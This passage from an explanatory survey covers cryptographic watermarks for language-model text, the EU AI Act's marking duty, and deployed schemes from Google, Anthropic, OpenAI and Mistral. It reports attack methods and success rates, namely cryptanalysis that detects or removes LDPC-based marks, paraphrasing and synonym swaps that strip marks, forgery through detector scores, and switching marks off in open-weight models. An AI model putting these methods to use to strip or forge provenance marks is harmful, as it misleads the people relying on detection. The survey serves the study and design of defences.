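Deleting a word shifts everything after it, so the checks no longer apply to the right positions. Christ and Gunn handle this by encoding each bit of the codeword as the majority of a block of T random bits. A random block typically has about √T more of one bit value than the other. If deletions are spread evenly over the text, the detector can divide the remaining text into equal blocks, each of which still mostly overlaps the original block. The majorities are then right more often than not, and the underlying code corrects the rest.

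The resulting watermark can handle random substitutions in any fixed share of the bits below 50%, combined with random deletions of any fixed share below 100%. The text must have high entropy and must not repeat its words too often, and it must be longer when the error rate is higher. This was the first undetectable watermark to tolerate a constant rate of errors. The proof for deletions assumes they are random, so it does not cover an editor who chooses where to delete.

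Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, removed that restriction. Their code tolerates a constant rate of substitutions, insertions and deletions, even if an adversary chooses where to make them. Each symbol stands for a position in an underlying codeword, so losing or adding a symbol does not displace the others. However, the number of different symbols has to grow with the security parameter, whereas a language model has a fixed vocabulary. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) shows how to convert any pseudorandom code that tolerates substitutions into one that tolerates edits, with no further cryptographic assumption.

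All these guarantees assume that the editor changes only a limited amount of the text. Translation replaces nearly every token, so the guarantees don't cover it. The removal theorem applies to these schemes as it does to the 2023 scheme.

### Attacks on sparse parity checks

A proof that a code is secure for large enough λ doesn't establish which codeword length an operator should choose. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (December 2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues calculated how much computation attacks on Christ and Gunn's code would take at realistic sizes. For text they considered codewords of up to 2^17 bits, enough for 4,096 tokens of 32 bits each, and checks on 3 to 14 positions. Their attackers know the encoding key, which the design allows an operator to publish. A company that marks only its own output could keep this key secret, which would make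 the attacks harder.

One attack recovers some of the secret checks by computing the combinations for each half of a check separately and looking for matches. It takes about 2^21 operations for checks on three positions and 2^100 for checks on fourteen. Another attack exploits a flaw in how the published schemes generate keys. With three or four positions per check, practically every key for text makes some pairs of codeword bits agree except for noise. An attacker who finds these pairs can detect the watermark with about 2^23 (eight million) operations, which a laptop can easily do. The nominal security level for three positions was 2^48.

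The remaining attack removes the mark. The attacker works out which bits the encoder flipped on purpose, then adds errors only to other bits, so that no error undoes a flip and the total exceeds what the detector can tolerate. For text, this takes about 2^73 operations, almost regardless of the number of positions per check. A computer doing a trillion operations per second would need about 300 years, but cryptographers usually want an attack to require 2^128 operations.

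Wang and colleagues propose longer codewords, checks on more positions and a slower key-generation method that makes weak keys extremely rare. These changes deal with the two detection attacks. 128-bit security against removal would require codewords of more than 2^24 bits, but the longest responses they considered, 32,768 tokens, provide only 2^20 bits.

Wang and colleagues also found a more immediate problem when they implemented the watermark on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with 1,024 tokens per response and 18 bits per token. At normal settings, even the key holder could not detect the mark. The researchers had to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, to 1.4 before the detector found the mark in 60% of responses. At that temperature, the text was hard to read and often switched between languages.

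Low entropy per bit explains this failure. If a text agrees with its codeword in only 55% of bits, a check on three positions holds 50.05% of the time. A detector would need about 25 million checks for that rate to differ from chance by five standard deviations, and this implementation had about 17,500. Christ and Gunn also suggest assigning a single random bit to each token, which should improve the agreement, but a response of 1,024 tokens would then carry a codeword of only 1,024 bits.

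The attacks defeat particular parameters and a particular key generator, but they do not refute the definition of a pseudorandom code or the theorem about Christ and Gunn's construction. When each check uses logarithmically many positions, trying every possible check takes more than polynomial time. Christ and Gunn had already corrected one parameter after an anonymous reviewer pointed out that their original version of the planted XOR assumption was false. They reduced the number of samples, which repaired the assumption without weakening the results. No choice of parameters can get around the removal theorem, however. If a model lets users fix the start of a response, no undetectable watermark for it can survive every efficient user. The 2023 scheme does not use parity checks, so the new attacks do not affect it.

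In the same month, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, presented codes that tolerate errors chosen by an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows the secret key, as long as the number of errors stays within the code's limit. Earlier pseudorandom codes could be attacked in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial. The new codes are meant to resist attacks that run for up to subexponential time, which is much longer. Their security relies on a new conjecture that noisy codewords of certain ordinary codes look random after their positions are secretly shuffled. Whether a more established assumption, such as LPN, can provide the same level of security is an open question.

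## Text watermarks in law and in use, 2023 to 2026

On 2 August 2026, European law began to require machine-readable marks in generated text. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have described the watermarks they use or plan to use. None of them adopted Christ, Gunn and Zamir's 2023 scheme or the codes that followed it, and none of their watermarks is undetectable in the sense Christ, Gunn and Zamir defined.

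### From voluntary promises to a legal duty

The first political commitments on watermarking did not cover text. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or other ways of tracing the origin of generated sound and images. An executive order that October included text, but on watermarking it mainly called for reports and guidance from government agencies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

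Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and to make sure it is detectable as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

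Models launched before 2 August 2026 have a transition period, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. About 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law by that date. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the code accepts watermarking as one way of marking content and commits signatories to providing detection systems. The code does not set up a common test for those systems or a shared interface to them. The European Commission can impose binding rules if the code proves inadequate.

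California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, but not in text. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, generally require a visible notice on generated text and a hidden label in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Copying the text into another document removes the metadata but not a statistical watermark, which is in the words themselves.

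### Gemini and Claude

Google has marked the text of Gemini, its chatbot, since 2024. The method, SynthID-Text, is public, and so is a version of the code. The program chooses each token in a tournament:

1. It draws candidates from the next-token distribution, with repeats allowed. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates.
2. For each round, a keyed pseudorandom function of the preceding tokens and the candidate gives every candidate a "g-value", which can be simply 0 or 1.
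3. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher g-value advances. A coin toss settles ties.
4. The program writes the winner of the last round.

The detector recomputes the g-values and averages them over the text. The average should be close to 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

Suppose that "big" and "large" are equally likely and that the tournament has one round. If the key gives "big" a 1 and "large" a 0, "big" wins unless both candidates are "large", so its probability rises to 75%. If the values are reversed, it falls to 25%, and if they are equal, it stays at 50%. The average over all keys is 50%, and SynthID-Text can be distortion-free in this sense. Google also offers a stronger setting without this property. But an operator doesn't use a new key for each response. With the key and the context fixed, a second round that also favours "big" raises its probability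 to about 94%, and after many rounds one word wins nearly every time. A user who repeats a prompt can therefore notice the bias, much as with Aaronson's scheme.

Google compared nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no difference in user feedback between watermarked and unwatermarked ones. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the comparison itself and used the distortion-free setting, where equal quality follows from the construction.

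In August 2026, Anthropic announced that every Claude model launched from 2 August would carry a watermark based on SynthID-Text. The mark applies to all generated text, and users cannot switch it off. According to Every's online guide *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026), it applies worldwide because Anthropic cannot reliably limit it to Europe. The company said that the mark has no practical effect on quality and contains no identifying information. Many users did not believe this, and some cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that was supposed to remove the mark collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

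Outsiders could not settle the dispute because Anthropic has not released its settings or pairs of marked and unmarked responses. So Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text, in its distortion-free setting, on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated a marked and an unmarked answer to each of 500 prompts, plus a second unmarked answer from a different random seed. The marked and unmarked answers differed no more than the two unmarked ones did, and a language model used as a judge did not clearly favor either kind.

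The results for code were slightly worse. On Llama, 60.7% of marked programs passed their tests, compared with 63.8% of unmarked ones, while Gemma showed no loss. A watermark that is distortion-free on average could still cause such a drop, because a fixed key biases the model's choices in the same way whenever a context recurs. The experiment still gives little support to the claim that watermarking must ruin code, though it cannot show how Claude's own settings affect code.

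### OpenAI's textGrain and a new scheme from Mistral

OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. Its reasons included the false accusations that even a low error rate would produce at scale, and the burden on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to help them write. On 5 October 2026, the company announced a new watermark, textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex would mark eligible text in the EU within weeks. Business customers anywhere could switch the mark on for the models they access through OpenAI's programming interface, but it would not be a global default.

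textGrain limits how much of the model's random choice the key may take over. Fan Xiaoli (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, interviewed Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, who gave a simplified example. A model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average stays at 50%. With any one key, the choice has 0.88 bits of entropy left out of the original 1 bit. Aaronson's rule would leave none, because key and context together determine the word. The designers of textGrain set a budget for this loss of entropy, which keeps repeated answers more varied. The price is a weaker signal, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyses how a detector can make the most of what remains.

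In OpenAI's tests, which targeted a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Fan reports that in a test on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% after they replaced 25%. Making that many changes doesn't require a sophisticated attack. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

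The French company Mistral published another design, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, on 2 December 2026. It starts from Aaronson's rule but holds several sets of keys and picks one at random for each request, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. At a target of 0.1% false alarms, its detector found the mark in 91% to 95% of 256-token responses. In Mistral's comparison, this was a higher detection rate than those of SynthID-Text and textGrain at a similar loss of variety.

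### How these marks compare with the 2023 scheme

All these designs can preserve a token's distribution on average over keys, but undetectability requires more. Mistral measures how much more similar watermarking makes the answers to a repeated prompt. A program that can measure a loss of variety can use it to detect the watermark.

A company that has announced its watermark has little reason to hide that it exists. Christ and colleagues wanted undetectability chiefly as a guarantee of quality, and for a single response the weaker property gives much the same guarantee. The difference matters more when someone asks for a hundred product names or a thousand synthetic survey answers, because the quality of the set depends partly on its variety. This is the weakness that textGrain and Keyrings are designed to reduce.

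The deployed marks also have far higher false-alarm rates than the 2023 scheme, whose rate is negligible. A university that checks 10,000 essays written without AI should expect about 100 false alarms at a rate of 1%, or ten at 0.1%. OpenAI could choose a stricter threshold, but its detector would then miss more marked text. If the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of the same width, cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million would reduce detection of the 400-token psychology passages from 95% to roughly 20%. Google's published detector can also return "uncertain". Nemecek and colleagues found no deployment that had disclosed how its detector was calibrated, and the AI Act sets no maximum error rate.

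Low-entropy text limits every scheme. According to Rijo, OpenAI says detection is substantially worse for mathematics than for psychology. In Nemecek and colleagues' experiment, the detector identified 39% of watermarked 200-token prose passages at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. These results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because the models, texts and detectors were different. For code, the detector did little better than chance, scoring a watermarked program higher than an unmarked one only 55% to 57% of the time. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

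A company could protect code by switching its watermark off where the next token is nearly certain, much as the 2023 scheme starts marking only after enough entropy has accumulated. Anthropic acknowledges that code carries less of its watermark, but it does not disclose whether it uses such a cut-off. Article 50 applies to code as well as prose, and without that disclosure customers and regulators cannot tell how much of Claude's output is detectable in practice.

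### Who may check a text

All these detectors need the secret key, so the provider decides who can use them. OpenAI lets researchers and expert organisations apply for access to its detector but keeps it off the public web, citing the risk of missed marks and false alarms. Anthropic promised a detection service for outside parties, but Stellman (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people still could not test for the mark.

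Under this arrangement, a student whose essay a detector has flagged can challenge the result only with the provider's own tool. *DHMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark with a public key, argues that universities, journalists and courts should be able to verify a mark without sending the text back to the company. Secret keys also make privacy promises hard to check. If a provider gave each customer a different key, it could identify which customer generated a text by finding the key that matches, without adding anything to the text. Only an audit of the provider's keys could rule this out.

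Publishing the key of an ordinary watermark would let anyone run the detector, but also write text that passes it, such as a defamatory article that appears to be Claude's work. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues measured how much access to a detector helps attackers remove or forge marks under several schemes. For a version of Aaronson's scheme, paraphrasing removed the mark from 70% of texts without a detector, from 81% with a detector that answers only yes or no, and from nearly all with one that shows a score for each token. Token scores made a much larger difference to forgery. Changing 10% of the words of a human text created a false mark in 0.3% of cases with a yes-or-no detector and in 56% with token scores.

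These results complicate a proposal by Nemecek and colleagues that providers offer detectors that report a score, so that outsiders can check error rates. Milis and colleagues found that even a single score for the whole text reveals almost as much as scores for individual tokens, because an attacker can change a word and see how the score changes. Giving the public a yes-or-no answer and accredited auditors the scores would avoid most of this problem, but someone would have to decide which auditors to accredit.

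Milis and colleagues suggest instead that the program watermark about half of the tokens with a public key, so that anyone can check them, and the rest with a private key. If an attacker uses the public detector to add or remove the mark, the two halves no longer match. The provider can notice this imbalance, but outsiders would still depend on the provider to tell them about it. In their tests, the strongest forgery fooled the combined detector on almost every text, but the imbalance exposed most of the forgeries.

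Fairoze and colleagues, who had also implemented the 2023 scheme, proposed a cryptographic solution that year. Their watermark is a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can verify with a public key. The model writes an opening passage, and the program signs it. The program then hides the signature in the text that follows. It generates each short chunk repeatedly until the chunk's hash, a random-looking number computed from its words, gives the next bit of the signature. This takes about two attempts per bit. A reader recovers the bits from the text and uses the public key to check them against the opening.

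Without the private key, nobody can sign a new opening, so forgery is as hard as breaking the signature scheme. The text also looks ordinary to any efficient program that does not use the public key, which preserves the guarantee of quality. But once the public key is published, anyone can use it to detect the watermark.

The main weakness is the length of text required. A 256-bit signature with five tokens per bit would take up 1,280 tokens, in addition to the opening. Fairoze and colleagues use error correction to handle chunks with too little entropy, but Milis and colleagues note that detection still needs an unbroken stretch of text to survive. They believe no existing cryptographic scheme is robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

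Robustness helps forgers who edit a model's text. A mark that survives changes to 10% of the words also survives the deletion of "not" or the insertion of a different person's name, so the text would still pass as the model's even though its meaning had changed. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a robust mark with a fragile one that uses a separate key. If the detector finds only the robust mark, it reports tampering.

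### For and against mandatory marking

One argument for a legal duty to watermark text is that it would do little harm. In tests so far, watermarks like SynthID-Text have had little or no measurable effect on prose, and most people who paste a chatbot's answer into a document have no reason to disguise it. A common rule would also make providers that watermark less likely to lose customers to those that don't. After Anthropic's announcement, dissatisfied customers could move to a rival that did not mark its text, which would be harder if every large provider had to. As AI agents write more messages on people's behalf, recipients could also use watermarks to recognize the messages a program wrote.

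Critics can object that the duty mostly affects honest users. Anyone who wants to hide AI use can ask another model to reword the text, and Anthropic says that a complete rewrite removes its mark. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text. A regulator might still accept this limitation if the aim is to label large volumes of unedited text rather than to catch individual cheats.

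A positive result can also mislead, because the mark can appear on human writing that Claude has edited, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*. The AI Act exempts standard editing, but a program that marks everything the model writes also marks the corrected version of someone's own essay. If the model changes only a few commas, it is mostly copying, so there is little entropy and the mark should be faint. A thorough polish gives the model many more choices, so the mark can be stronger. Li told Fan that the watermark cannot show how much of a text came from the model and how much from a person. Published error rates for such mixed texts are scarce, which is a serious gap if schools or employers start to treat a mark as proof of authorship. People who use AI mainly to correct their language, including many non-native speakers, are the most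 exposed to this mistake.

The rule is even harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 50, so providers of these systems must also mark their output. But these watermarks are part of the program that draws the tokens, and with an open-weight model the user runs that program. Nemecek and colleagues switched SynthID-Text on and off in their two models by changing a setting, and anyone who downloads the models can do the same.
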